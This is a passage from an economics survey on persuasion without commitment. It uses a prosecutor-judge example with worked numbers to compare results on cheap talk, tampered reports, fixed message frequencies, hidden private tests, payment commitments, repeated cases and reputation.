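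The platform's best plan leaves the user with no net gain at the outset. If he later became more certain than he was at the start, the remaining information would not be worth his time and he would leave. If he became less certain, he could gain from staying, and the platform would change its plan to take that gain for itself. A credible plan must therefore keep him exactly as uncertain as he was at the start until a rare, decisive signal arrives. Where guilt and innocence play symmetric roles, his belief could still jump between a 0.7 and a 0.3 probability of guilt, because he is equally uncertain at both.

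In Koh and Sanguanmoo's three-date example, by contrast, the receiver grows more certain at every date because he is counting down to a fixed date. As his remaining wait gets shorter, the value of what he has yet to learn must shrink too. When a decisive signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment, his expected wait never gets shorter, so the information has to remain equally valuable to him.

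The limit on attention also changes what the receiver finally learns. A sender who wants only attention can eventually reveal the whole truth if there is no limit, but when there is one, she chooses which information fills his capacity. Hébert and Zhong find that a platform that profits from all engagement gives users only information they care about, but in rare, large pieces, and leads them to more extreme beliefs than they would choose to reach on their own. A platform that profits only from engagement with irrelevant material, such as advertisements, mixes in just enough useful content to keep users there.

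### Moving the goalposts

*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies an employer who knows how long a task will take and wants a worker to keep at it for as long as possible. In a numerical version by Koh and colleagues, an easy task takes one unit of time and a hard one takes two. The worker starts out 80% sure that the task is hard, in which case he would not begin.

Under Ely and Szydlowski's plan, there is an overall probability of 0.7 that the employer announces at the start that the task is hard, in which case the worker quits. If the worker hears nothing, his probability that the task is hard falls to 1/3, just low enough for him to start. The employer reveals the truth at time 0.75, when the worker has done enough that he is willing to finish even a hard task.

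The employer must be able to commit to this plan, because at time 0.75 she would rather keep quiet for longer. Koh and colleagues replace the late announcement with a gradual one. Between time 0 and time 0.75, news that the task is easy arrives at random. If no such news comes, the worker slowly becomes surer that the task is hard, and he is certain of it by time 0.75. He stays just willing to work throughout, so the employer cannot gain by revising the plan. An early report that the task is easy does not reduce the employer's payoff either, since the worker still works until he has finished the task. The two plans produce the same effort in every case, so the employer gets the highest payoff she could get with commitment, even when she cannot commit.

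### When the sender cannot keep her promise

Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, reach a less favourable conclusion. In their model, the receiver decides when to take an irreversible step, such as launching a product or recalling a drug, while public news keeps changing how attractive that step is. The sender can investigate one further fact, such as the product's quality, and wants the receiver to wait longer than he would choose to.

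If the sender can commit, her best plan is to stay silent and reveal everything at a later date. Without commitment, this plan is credible only if her interests are close enough to the receiver's. Otherwise she says nothing until he is about to act, then releases just enough evidence to give him a chance of learning something that makes him indifferent between acting and waiting. This strategy is called *pipetting*, and the receiver gains nothing from the evidence she releases this way.

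A two-year example shows the problem. A regulator thinks a drug is dangerous with probability 0.6. His payoff is 1 from recalling a dangerous drug and −1 from recalling a safe one, and he values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. The company earns 1 for each year the drug stays on sale. Recalling the drug now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the regulator.

| What the company can do | Drug recalled this year | Drug recalled next year | Average years on sale |
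|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing in either year | 100% | – | 0 |
| Choose each year's test in that year | 20% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Commit now to next year's test | 0% | 22% | 1.78 |

With commitment, the company promises a test next year that will prove the drug dangerous in 22% of cases. The regulator waits because this is worth 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.2, to him today. Without commitment, the company would run a weaker test next year, which would find danger in only 20% of cases and leave his belief at 0.5 in the rest. That test would be worth 0.18 to him today, no more than recalling the drug next year without any test, so he would not wait for it. The company therefore has to run the weaker test this year.

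Now suppose the sender's bias is small because lawsuits would make it unprofitable to sell a dangerous drug in the second year. The company would then want to know the truth next year and would reveal it without having committed to do so. Full disclosure next year is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the regulator, so he waits.

### Why the answers differ

The recall example has no outside news, and its result does not depend on restricting players to Markov strategies, because both sides can reason backwards from a last period. The difference comes entirely from the order of moves. If the company had to choose next year's test before the regulator decided whether to wait, as in the game of Koh and Sanguanmoo, it would get its best committed payoff of 1.78.

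Outside news creates a separate difficulty in the full model of Orlov and colleagues. To make her plan credible, the sender has to keep the receiver indifferent by giving him information that makes acting now more attractive. Koh and colleagues point out that she may not yet have that information. If the market for a new product has just collapsed, even proof of high quality may not make an immediate launch attractive. Only news of a recovery would, and nobody has that news yet. The manager then strictly prefers to wait, and would still wait if the sender revealed somewhat less than she promised.

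The Markov restriction seems to matter least. Orlov and colleagues consider only Markov perfect equilibria, which excludes a receiver who responds to remembered broken promises. With an unlimited horizon, such a receiver might make the sender keep her promises by acting as soon as she missed a date. The plan in *Attention Capture* does not rely on memory, because the receiver can tell how many dates remain from whether the current belief is 1/3, 2/9 or 1/9.

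Outside news can also hurt a sender who wants the receiver to act sooner. Without such news, she would release her evidence at once and have no reason to say more. In Orlov and colleagues' model, the receiver may want to wait for the market to develop, and while he waits, she is tempted to hurry him with more information. He waits for that information too, which tempts her to release it even earlier. In equilibrium she reveals everything immediately, and for some priors she is worse off than if she had no information to offer. Like the prosecutor in Bizzotto and Vigier's model, she would benefit if she could promise to stay silent.

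Chen and Liu (2026), in *Accelerator and Brake*, also find that the result depends on what the receiver learns elsewhere. Their receiver works on a risky project and grows more pessimistic the longer he goes without a breakthrough. The sender knows how valuable a breakthrough would be, and wants him to work until a certain date and then stop. If he is optimistic enough to continue past that date without information from her, her best dynamic plan is the static one, and she can carry it out without commitment. If he would stop before then, she needs commitment to keep him working.

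A sender who cannot commit in advance may be able to hire someone who can. Orlov and colleagues suggest this is one reason drug companies delegate trials to contract research organisations. Their model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative on average than in-house trials but will take place much later.

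## When the sender can misreport or hide results

So far, the judge has seen every result exactly as the prosecutor obtained it. Suppose evidence is instant again and the judge rules only once, but the prosecutor can now misstate or hide her results. How much she loses depends on what she can alter.

### Messages that prove nothing

Cheap talk is the extreme case, where the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can send any message without penalty. Lipnowski and Ravid study this problem in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) for a sender who cares about the receiver's action but not about the state.

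Every message such a sender uses must earn her the same payoff. If one earned more than another, she would send the better one in every state and never use the other. In the trial, the judge's beliefs must average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves his belief at 0.3 or below. He acquits after that message and she gets 0, so she must get 0 from every other message too. She therefore wins no cases, compared with 30% under full disclosure and 60% with commitment.

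We can read this off the graph of her indirect payoff v. A committed sender can join two points on the graph with any straight line, whereas cheap talk restricts her to horizontal lines. Her best payoff is the height at the prior of the *quasi-concave envelope*, the smallest quasi-concave function that is nowhere below v. A function is quasi-concave if, between any two beliefs, it never falls below the lower of its values at those two beliefs. The envelope therefore fills each valley in the graph up to the height of the lower peak beside it. With two states, its height at the prior μ₀ is the smaller of two numbers:

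- the highest value of v at beliefs of μ₀ or less
- the highest value of v at beliefs of μ₀ or more

In the trial these are 0 and 1, so the envelope's height is 0. The step function has no valley to fill.

### When cheap talk recovers part of the gain

Lipnowski and Ravid give an example in which the sender's payoff is lowest when the receiver is unsure. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is good. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he does nothing.

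Without information, the lawmaker does nothing. If he believed whatever the think tank told him, it would always recommend reform 2. The think tank can solve this problem by recommending reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. This makes the recommendation less reliable. After hearing it, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, so he is willing to toss a coin between passing it and doing nothing.

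| Recommendation | Share of cases | Chance that reform 2 is good | Think tank's payoff, cheap talk | Think tank's payoff, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reform 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1 | 5/3 |

The lawmaker learns the same information in both cases. With commitment, he can pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommends it, but with cheap talk he has to reject it half the time, because otherwise the think tank would never recommend reform 1.

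The same method works in general. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender can use cheap talk to get a given payoff above her no-information payoff if and only if some experiment gives her at least that much after every result. She can then weaken the results that favour her most until every result gives her the same payoff. She can't raise the payoff from a result that gives her too little, which is why cheap talk doesn't help the prosecutor. They also show that, with finitely many states and actions, at almost every prior either cheap talk already gives the sender the highest payoff she could get at any belief, or commitment would strictly help her.

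The think tank's equilibrium depends on the lawmaker tossing his coin in just the right way, so it may seem fragile. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) examines the two-state case where the receiver has a little information of his own. A cheap-talk payoff above the no-information level survives only if at least one message rules out a state. If neither does, the sender must be willing to send both messages in both states. But the receiver's own information tends to point towards the truth, so the sender expects him to react differently in the two states and can't be indifferent between the messages in both. The think tank's equilibrium meets the condition, because a recommendation of reform 1 rules out that reform 2 is good.

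### A report that she can sometimes tamper with

Many institutions lie between these extremes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who publicly announces an official experiment. With probability χ, the result reaches the receiver unaltered. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends any message she likes. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

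In the trial, a prosecutor who can tamper always reports a flag. An innocent defendant is therefore flagged with probability

1 − χ + χ × (share of innocent defendants the official test flags)

The judge convicts after a flag as long as this probability is at most 3/7. The prosecutor can make up for her own expected tampering by announcing a stricter official test:

| Chance that the official result stands | Innocent defendants the official test flags | Convictions |
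|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 80% | 28.6% | 60% |
| 60% | 4.8% | 60% |
| 57.1% (4/7) | 0% | 60% |
| Anything lower | No test works | 0% |

She keeps the full static optimum as long as χ is at least 4/7. Below that, her payoff drops straight to zero, because tampering alone would flag more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, and even a perfect official test would leave the judge's belief in guilt after a flag below 0.5.

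Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden drop of this kind occurs at some prior and some χ, unless a receiver who knew the truth would give the sender her favourite outcome in every state. The drop rarely comes as soon as χ falls below 1. It cannot come that early if the receiver will take the sender's favourite action at some belief that rules out no state, as the judge does at 0.5. If the judge convicted only when certain, however, the prosecutor could win 30% of cases with χ = 1 and none with any lower value. If the judge required 95% certainty, the official result would have to stand at least 97.7% of the time for the prosecutor to win any cases.

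With more than two actions, the sender's payoff can also fall gradually. Lipnowski and colleagues find it by combining the two envelopes. The messages she sends when tampering must all give her the same payoff, so the quasi-concave envelope limits that payoff. Her other messages come only from the official report. They can't give her a higher payoff, because she would then send them when tampering too. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cap v at the payoff from the tampering messages before taking the concave envelope for the other messages.

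In their main example, the receiver is better off when the sender can sometimes change the report. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and a small one (1) otherwise. If the leader can never change the bank's report, the firm invests 1.5 on average and gains nothing from the report. If the leader can change it one-third of the time, he has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The judge never benefits in this way, because the stricter official test offsets the tampering and his beliefs are still 0 and 0.5.

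### Messages whose frequencies she cannot change

Outsiders often can't check how a school graded each student, but they can see how many received an A. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender who can reassign messages among cases as long as each message keeps its announced frequency. A prosecutor who has announced that she will flag sixty of every hundred defendants must flag that many, but she can choose which ones.

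She has no reason to depart from the 3/7 test. Let λ(m) be the frequency of message m and w(m) her payoff from what the judge does after it. Since she does not care about guilt, her average payoff is

Σₘ λ(m) × w(m)

The state does not appear in this formula. Reassigning messages leaves every λ(m) unchanged, and the judge responds the same way because he can't detect the change. Her payoff is therefore the same whomever she flags. The same proof applies to any experiment and any sender who is indifferent to the state, so such a sender always keeps the static optimum, here 0.6. Under cheap talk, flagging everyone destroys her credibility, and the restriction rules that out.

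But the proof shows only that she gains nothing by cheating. Since she also loses nothing, even a slight preference about whom to flag will decide what she does. Lin and Liu illustrate both possibilities with the trial's numbers, where 30% of cases are good and the receiver needs a belief of at least 0.5.

A used-car dealer gets 2 for any car she sells. An unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Thirty of every hundred cars are good. Under the optimal test, she passes all thirty good cars and thirty bad ones, which earns her 120. If buyers trusted her, she could fail the good cars and pass sixty bad ones instead. She would still sell sixty cars but keep the thirty good ones, for a total of 150. Any other informative test would tempt her in the same way, so buyers ignore her ratings and she sells nothing.

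A school gets a payoff of 2 for placing an able student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for a student who finds no job. Passing weak students in place of able ones would lower its payoff, so it strictly prefers to follow the optimal test, and employers hire 60% of its students.

A prosecutor who even slightly prefers convicting the guilty is in the same position as the school and keeps her 60% conviction rate. One who slightly prefers convicting the innocent, perhaps because she is protecting the guilty, wins no cases. The first kind is surely more common, so the trial is a favourable case. Sellers seem more likely to resemble the car dealer, since keeping a good product is usually worth more than keeping a bad one.

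With more states and actions, the sender can also move messages around in longer cycles. Lin and Liu show that a plan is credible exactly when no such cycle raises her payoff. As a result, she may gain nothing from persuasion even if she broadly shares the receiver's leanings. In one of Lin and Liu's examples with four actions, both sides prefer higher actions more strongly in the better state. A committed sender would get about 0.84, but the frequency restriction limits her to the 0.80 she would get by staying silent.

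The receiver needs many cases to observe a frequency. They may arrive all at once, as with a graduating class, or one after another. Jain shows that in the second case the receiver can enforce the restriction himself by counting messages.

### Extra tests that she runs in private

A sender who can't falsify results may still hide them. In the model of Dai and colleagues, for example, a drug company runs extra trials after its public one and can keep their results private. When the sender shows the result of a private experiment, the receiver also sees which experiment produced it, but he doesn't know how many private experiments she was able to run.

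In the trial, the prosecutor has no reason to test further after the 3/7 test. Dai and colleagues therefore find an equilibrium in which she wins the full 60%, whatever the judge believes about how many extra tests she can run. Other equilibria may exist. If the judge thinks she could run any number of extra tests, then in one equilibrium he assumes innocence unless she has ruled it out, and she reveals the truth at once and wins only 30%. She never does worse than 30%, because she can always run a fully revealing public test, after which she has nothing left to hide.

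The sender cannot reach the static optimum in any equilibrium if two conditions hold. Her optimal experiment must sometimes produce a belief at which she would gain by proving the true state, and the receiver must be sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run.

For an example of both, suppose the judge can acquit, give a short sentence or give a long one. He chooses the short sentence once his belief in guilt reaches 1/3 and the long one once it reaches 2/3. The prosecutor gets 0 from an acquittal, 1 from a short sentence and 1.5 from a long one. With a prior of 0.3, her optimal experiment produces a belief of 1/3 in 90% of cases, so her expected payoff is 0.9. But at that belief she would like to run one more test in private and show the result only if it proved guilt. The judge would then treat her silence as a sign of innocence, and his belief would fall below 1/3.

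If she can run at most one extra test, a formula from Dai and colleagues gives her payoff in her best equilibrium:

| Chance that she can run an extra test | Her best equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.79 |
| 67% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

The judge's uncertainty about how many extra tests the sender can run hurts her. If he knows that she can run exactly one, she can run an uninformative test and show him the result, which proves that she is hiding nothing. If he is almost certain how many she can run, there is an equilibrium in which she gets almost the full payoff.

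When enough capacities are possible, the outcome cannot be close to the static optimum. A prosecutor who can run one more test than another can imitate the other, then use the spare test to find out the truth and show it only when that helps her. If the outcome were close to the static optimum, each extra test would raise the prosecutor's average payoff by a fixed amount. With enough possible capacities, her payoff would then exceed its maximum.

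Arieli and Stewart's more optimistic result depends on their looser equilibrium concept, which lets a judge who unexpectedly sees conclusive proof of guilt still believe that the defendant is innocent. This removes the temptation to run the extra test. Dai and colleagues require the judge to give no weight to a state that the evidence has ruled out, which seems more reasonable when he can verify the evidence. Both approaches give the same result for the original trial.

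### Paying for false statements

A sender who can't commit to an experiment may be able to commit to payments, as a shopkeeper does by offering a refund on defective goods. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026), the sender's messages are still cheap talk, but before she learns the state she commits to payments that depend on the receiver's action and the true state, which a third party verifies afterwards. She can promise to pay the receiver or to destroy ("burn") the money.

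Suppose the prosecutor promises to burn a fixed sum whenever the judge convicts an innocent defendant. If the sum is above 1, the value of a conviction, she tells the truth and wins 30% of cases. If it is lower, she always asks for a conviction and the judge ignores her. No fixed sum both leads her to ask for the conviction of exactly 3/7 of innocent defendants and leaves her better off than telling the truth.

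The sender can reach the static optimum with a lottery. She publicly commits to a 4/7 chance that the penalty applies and a 3/7 chance that it doesn't, and only she sees the draw before she speaks. She always asks the judge to convict a guilty defendant. If the defendant is innocent, she asks for a conviction only when there is no penalty, which happens 3/7 of the time. The judge's belief after such a request is 0.5, so he convicts, and she wins 60% of cases without burning any money. Geffner proves that with any finite number of states and actions, lotteries over burning schemes give the sender exactly the static optimum in her best equilibrium. As with other cheap talk, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge ignores her.

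The prosecutor can remove that risk by paying the judge. He earns 0.7 on average if he acquits everyone and 0.3 if he convicts everyone, so a payment of 0.4 per conviction makes him willing to convict every defendant. If she also promises to burn money after an acquittal, he convicts in every equilibrium, and she never has to burn any. She keeps 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 per case, the same as the static optimum.

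The two payoffs are equal only because a conviction is worth as much to her as a correct verdict is to him. If a conviction were worth 2 to her, paying him would leave her with 1.6 per case, compared with 1.2 from the static optimum. If it were worth 0.5, paying him would leave her with 0.1, compared with 0.3. Such a payment would be a bribe in court, but a seller can legally offer a discount.

Both schemes require outsiders to enforce payments, and the lottery also requires them to establish the truth after the verdict. A shopkeeper's customer usually finds out whether the goods are defective, but a wrongful conviction may never come to light. The penalty would not keep a prosecutor honest if she expected to escape it.

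## Whether repeated dealings restore the static optimum

A prosecutor whose statements prove nothing wins no cases if she meets the judge only once. Most prosecutors return to court regularly, so a lie that wins one case may make them lose a later one. Suppose she brings a long series of cases, each with a new defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3, independently of the others. In each case, she learns whether the defendant is guilty and then recommends conviction or acquittal. Her payoff is the share of cases she wins, with later cases discounted slightly. How close she can get to the static optimum of 60% depends mainly on what she and the judge can observe about past cases.

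### A judge who sees only her recommendations

Suppose the same judge hears every case and never learns who was guilty, and the prosecutor never learns the verdicts. Jain's examples are an adviser who doesn't see whether a client follows the advice, and a doctor who doesn't see whether a patient takes the medicine. The judge can still count how often the prosecutor sends each signal.

In Jain's construction, the judge divides the cases into blocks of, say, a hundred, and allows the prosecutor sixty recommendations to convict and forty to acquit in each block. He follows her recommendations until one quota runs out, then treats any further recommendation of that kind as the other kind. He therefore convicts exactly sixty defendants per block, whatever she recommends. As with Lin and Liu's fixed frequencies, a prosecutor who doesn't care about guilt gains nothing by changing which sixty are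 convicted, so she is willing to follow the 3/7 test.

The number of recommendations to convict varies by chance, so the judge has to override the prosecutor in about 4% of cases when a block contains a hundred. That share falls to about 0.4% in a block of ten thousand, so he nearly always follows her when blocks are long.

By Jain's main theorem, patient players can get as close as they like to any payoffs that are possible in a single meeting with fixed message frequencies, and to any average of such payoffs. The state may persist from one period to the next, but the chance of moving to a given state must be the same from every other state. This covers independent cases and two-state processes in which the state tends to persist. If the states are independent, no other payoffs are possible, so a prosecutor who even slightly prefers convicting the innocent still wins nothing.

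When the state persists, the receiver can check more than frequencies. In one of Jain's examples, the sender reveals the state in every odd period and must repeat the same message in the next period. Swapping her messages in odd periods would raise her payoff there from 0.5 to 1, but she would then have to repeat the wrong message, which would lower her payoff in even periods from 2.67 to 1.83. The receiver gets 2.33 on average, whereas fixed frequencies alone could give him at most 2.

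Every conviction rate from 0 to 60% is possible, and the theorem does not determine which quota the players will settle on. The judge would prefer a quota of only thirty recommendations to convict, because the prosecutor would then be willing to name exactly the guilty defendants.

### Why exact rationality gives the opposite answer

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, also study a sender who gets no feedback, and conclude that an ongoing relationship often helps but "can never restore commitment". If the sender doesn't care about the state, repetition doesn't raise her payoff.

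For the trial, the proof is short. Let V be the highest average payoff the prosecutor can get when both sides act optimally after every possible history. As in one-shot cheap talk, at least one recommendation she uses leaves the judge unconvinced, and all of them must be worth the same to her. The unconvincing one earns her nothing now and at most V from later cases. If δ is the weight she puts on the future, then

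V ≤ (1 − δ) × 0 + δV

Because δ is below 1, V must be 0.

This argument does not apply to the quota system because the judge sometimes convicts even when he thinks guilt is unlikely. If the prosecutor has recommended too few convictions, the judge ends the block by convicting defendants she has just told him are innocent. This happens about twice in a block of a hundred. He would do better to acquit them, and the prosecutor would never find out.

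The prosecutor doesn't act quite optimally either. Since she discounts the future, she prefers to get her sixty convictions early, so her best response to the quota is to recommend conviction in the first sixty cases regardless of guilt. Margaria and Smolin (2018), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, give this as the reason statistical tests work badly on a sender who is indifferent to the state. If each case counts 0.01% less than the one before, bringing convictions forward raises her average payoff by only about 0.0012. But her recommendations would then carry no information, and the judge would ignore them.

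Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, which allows both departures. For any small margin, there must be one pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than that margin by changing strategy, at every level of patience above some threshold. Kuvalekar and colleagues use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires each side to act optimally given its beliefs, with no margin. The two results are therefore compatible. Jain defends the looser concept as a natural way for a receiver to hold a sender to the overall pattern of her messages. This behavior seems more plausible for an employer who has sixty places to fill each year than for a judge who would have to convict people he believes innocent.

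### A judge whose verdicts she can see

The judge has a reason to honour such an arrangement if the prosecutor can see his verdicts. Margaria and Smolin study this case, still assuming that nobody ever checks the sender's reports.

Suppose the two sides aim for a 30% conviction rate. The prosecutor reports truthfully for a hundred cases, and the judge convicts everyone she says is guilty. If that produces 34 convictions, he ignores her and acquits the next 13 or so defendants, which brings her average back to 30%. If it produces only 25, he convicts the next 7 or so, whatever she reports. Her average payoff doesn't depend on what she reports, so she is willing to tell the truth. He is willing to make these mistakes knowingly because she would otherwise stop informing him.

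Margaria and Smolin prove that if the players are patient enough, this method can approximate any feasible payoffs that leave the receiver at least as well off as he would be without information. Their proof requires that the sender's payoff not depend on the state, that the receiver be able to gain from information, and that both players see the result of a public lottery in each period. Unlike Jain's, these equilibria are exact.

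The prosecutor can therefore get close to 60%, although the same theorem allows the judge to be right in almost every case. To give her nearly 60%, the judge can convict all the guilty and almost 3/7 of the people she truthfully reports as innocent, chosen by the lottery. These are nearly the verdicts of the static optimum, but the judge accepts the wrongful convictions in return for information that makes his other verdicts accurate, not because he has been persuaded.

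A threat to stop communicating may not be credible if both sides would later prefer to start again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies which payoffs can be sustained despite this problem. It finds that the receiver's highest such payoff, whenever one exists, comes from a similar arrangement in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver takes a compromise action in each state, chosen to maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs.

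### New judges who see the whole record

Now suppose a different judge hears each case and cares only about that verdict, so no judge has reason to make a concession today in return for better information tomorrow. But suppose each judge sees all the prosecutor's past recommendations and whether each earlier defendant was guilty.

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that such a complete record generally doesn't restore the static optimum, even if the prosecutor is very patient. Her optimal test randomly recommends conviction for some innocent defendants and acquittal for others, so both recommendations must be worth the same to her. Recommending acquittal earns her nothing today, while recommending conviction earns her 1. A wrongful conviction on her record must therefore lower her later payoffs by exactly 1 through lost trust, for example because the next few judges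 ignore her. She gains nothing overall from convicting the innocent, and her payoff is at most 0.3, the same as under full disclosure.

Best and Quigley's general formula values an experiment by the worst message that the sender uses in each state. For the test that flags 3/7 of innocent defendants, the three kinds of communication compare as follows:

| Kind of communication | Value when the defendant is guilty | Value when he is innocent | Average |
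|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | 3/7 | 0.6 |
| Repeated cases with a full record | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One case, cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a full record, and apart from exceptional cases, a patient sender can reach the static optimum only if her optimal experiment never randomises within a state and receivers learn past states without error. A test drive that shows only whether a match is above 0.4 meets the first condition, because the same match always gives the same result. If buyers also learn past matches without error, they can detect any misreport by the seller, so they need to punish only conduct that never occurs in equilibrium.

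Errors in the record are costly because they lead to punishment of honest senders. Suppose later findings of guilt or innocence are right with probability q. A wrongful recommendation then comes to light with probability q, so the punishment must cost 1/q to deter it. But a guilty defendant appears innocent with probability 1 − q, and the prosecutor then pays the same penalty for a correct recommendation. Her best payoff is

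0.3 × (2q − 1) ÷ q

This is 0.27 if findings are right 90% of the time, and 0.2 if they are right 75% of the time.

Best and Quigley solve the randomisation problem with a coin under a cup. Only the sender sees the coin before she speaks, but everyone sees it afterwards. In the trial, she could draw a number from 1 to 7 and, if the defendant is innocent, recommend conviction only when the number is 3 or lower. Later judges can check that she followed the rule, so they don't have to punish her for every wrongful conviction. With accurate findings, she gets the full 0.6. With findings that are right 90% of the time, she still gets about 0.58, because judges punish her only when she recommended conviction on a number above 3 and the defendant is later found innocent. Geffner's lottery works in much the same way, except that the sender risks losing money rather than trust.

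### Judges who see only a rating

A less detailed record can also help the prosecutor. Best and Quigley propose a *review aggregator*, an institution that rates her good or bad. A good rating lasts for many cases, after which the aggregator counts her wrongful recommendations. If it finds too many, it rates her bad for a fixed period, during which judges ignore her. Each judge sees only the current rating and doesn't know how soon the next review will be.

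For example, suppose reviews take place every thousand cases and she may wrongly recommend conviction up to 290 times between them. Since she discounts the future, she uses up this allowance early. She recommends conviction in roughly the first 414 cases whatever the facts, and then tells the truth. Over the thousand cases, she recommends conviction about 590 times, and about 300 of those defendants are guilty. A judge who doesn't know how many cases have passed since the last review therefore puts the probability of guilt after such a recommendation at 0.508, and he convicts. She wins 59% of cases and keeps her good rating.

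If judges could see the full record, those in the first 414 cases would know that her recommendations meant nothing, and they would acquit. The aggregator therefore has to hide the date as well as the individual results. Longer review periods also make the test more reliable when individual findings contain errors, so an honest sender rarely fails it by bad luck. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, states more broadly that coarse summary statistics can support any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion, without costly punishments.

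Best and Quigley connect this to a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. Studies they cite found that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and that share prices then responded more strongly to each one. This fits the idea that summaries make advice more credible. But the rule doesn't make brokerages publish how often they are right, so it seems closer to the judge who counts messages than to a record of accuracy.

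### A reputation for limited honesty

A full record can still be enough if judges are unsure what kind of prosecutor they face. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) suppose there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the prosecutor is a *behavioural type* who follows a fixed rule regardless of her interests. This type recommends conviction for all guilty defendants and for a fixed share, below 3/7, of innocent ones. An ordinary prosecutor can build a reputation by imitating this type.

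They use a 1992 theorem of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine to show that a sufficiently patient sender gets at least nearly the payoff of the fixed rule and at most about the static optimum. These bounds hold in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so she doesn't need judges to expect a favourable one. For example, if the behavioural type flags 40% of innocent defendants, the prosecutor gets at least nearly 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

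Reputation solves the problem of punishments that lower payoffs by rewarding honesty. When the prosecutor recommends acquittal for an innocent defendant, judges become more confident that she is the behavioural type. This gain in reputation can make up for the conviction she gave up. Once her reputation is very high, she recommends conviction every time and judges still trust her. She eventually loses her reputation, but if she is patient, this takes long enough that the later cases have little effect on her payoff.

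Mathevet and colleagues show that imitating a type whose rule is very close to the optimal test can backfire. If the type flags a share of innocent defendants too close to the optimal 3/7, the sender does no better than she would with no reputation to build, however patient she is, unless her reputation is already extremely high.

The reason seems to be that honesty then earns too little reputation. Judges convict on her word only if they expect her to recommend acquittal for at least 4/7 of innocent defendants. A type who does so only slightly more often is hard to tell apart from what they already expect. The table starts from a 10% probability that she is the behavioural type:

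| Share of innocent defendants the type flags | Payoff that a patient enough sender can nearly guarantee | Highest reputation after one honest report about an innocent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 14% |
| 40% | 0.58 | 10.5% |
| 42% | 0.594 | 10.15% |

A rule with a higher payoff therefore takes more patience to exploit.

### Senders who dislike lying

The reputation argument relies on judges thinking that a prosecutor might follow a randomised rule against her own interests. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) drops this assumption. Each recommendation that doesn't match the facts lowers the prosecutor's payoff by a fixed amount c, measured in convictions. Only she knows c, but everyone knows it is below 1. She would therefore lie about an innocent defendant whenever the judge was sure to believe her. As before, new judges see all past recommendations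 and the truth about each case.

If judges knew her cost, she could get at most 0.3 however patient she was. If they are unsure, a patient prosecutor with cost c can get close to

0.3 × [1 + (C − c) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4C)]

where C is the highest cost that judges think possible. For a prosecutor who doesn't mind lying at all, this gives:

| Highest lying cost judges think possible | Her best payoff |
|---|---|
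| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Just below 1 | Nearly 0.6 |

The result in the limit does not depend on how likely judges think the highest cost is, because a patient prosecutor can take a long time to build a reputation for having it. A prosecutor who actually has the highest cost gets only 0.3, because there is no type more trustworthy than her own for her to imitate.

In Pei's equilibrium, a prosecutor with a low lying cost lies more often than one with a high lying cost, so each lie lowers her reputation and each honest report about an innocent defendant raises it. After too many lies, judges trust her less often. When the highest lying cost is 0.5, a prosecutor with no lying cost can win 60% of the cases in which judges trust her. They trust her in about 81% of cases, which gives the 0.49 in the table.

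A prosecutor can do worse if judges think she might be too honest. Suppose some prosecutors would never lie, and others have a cost of lying above 1 but would still lie for a large enough future reward. Prosecutors in the second group can secure 0.3 by copying those who never lie. Pei shows that prosecutors with costs below 1 then cannot lie while passing as members of the second group, so they cannot reach their static optimum. The problem disappears if prosecutors can also send a free message at the start, because the honest ones can then identify themselves.

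Pei shows only that some equilibrium gives these high payoffs, and describes the result as a proof of concept because it covers a special class of games. Mathevet and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium, but it requires a behavioural type whose rule is close to the optimal one.

### A single case

The original trial has only one defendant and one verdict. The judge may learn the truth years later, but by then he has no further recommendations to ignore. He also can't enforce a quota, since a single recommendation to convict is consistent with both an honest 60% rule and a prosecutor who always recommends conviction.

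That trial is still a single dealing if it is spread over many months, because every report concerns the same defendant. The judge can't compare the prosecutor's statements with a series of independent facts, and the prosecutor can tell the same lie each month if nobody can verify the reports before the verdict.

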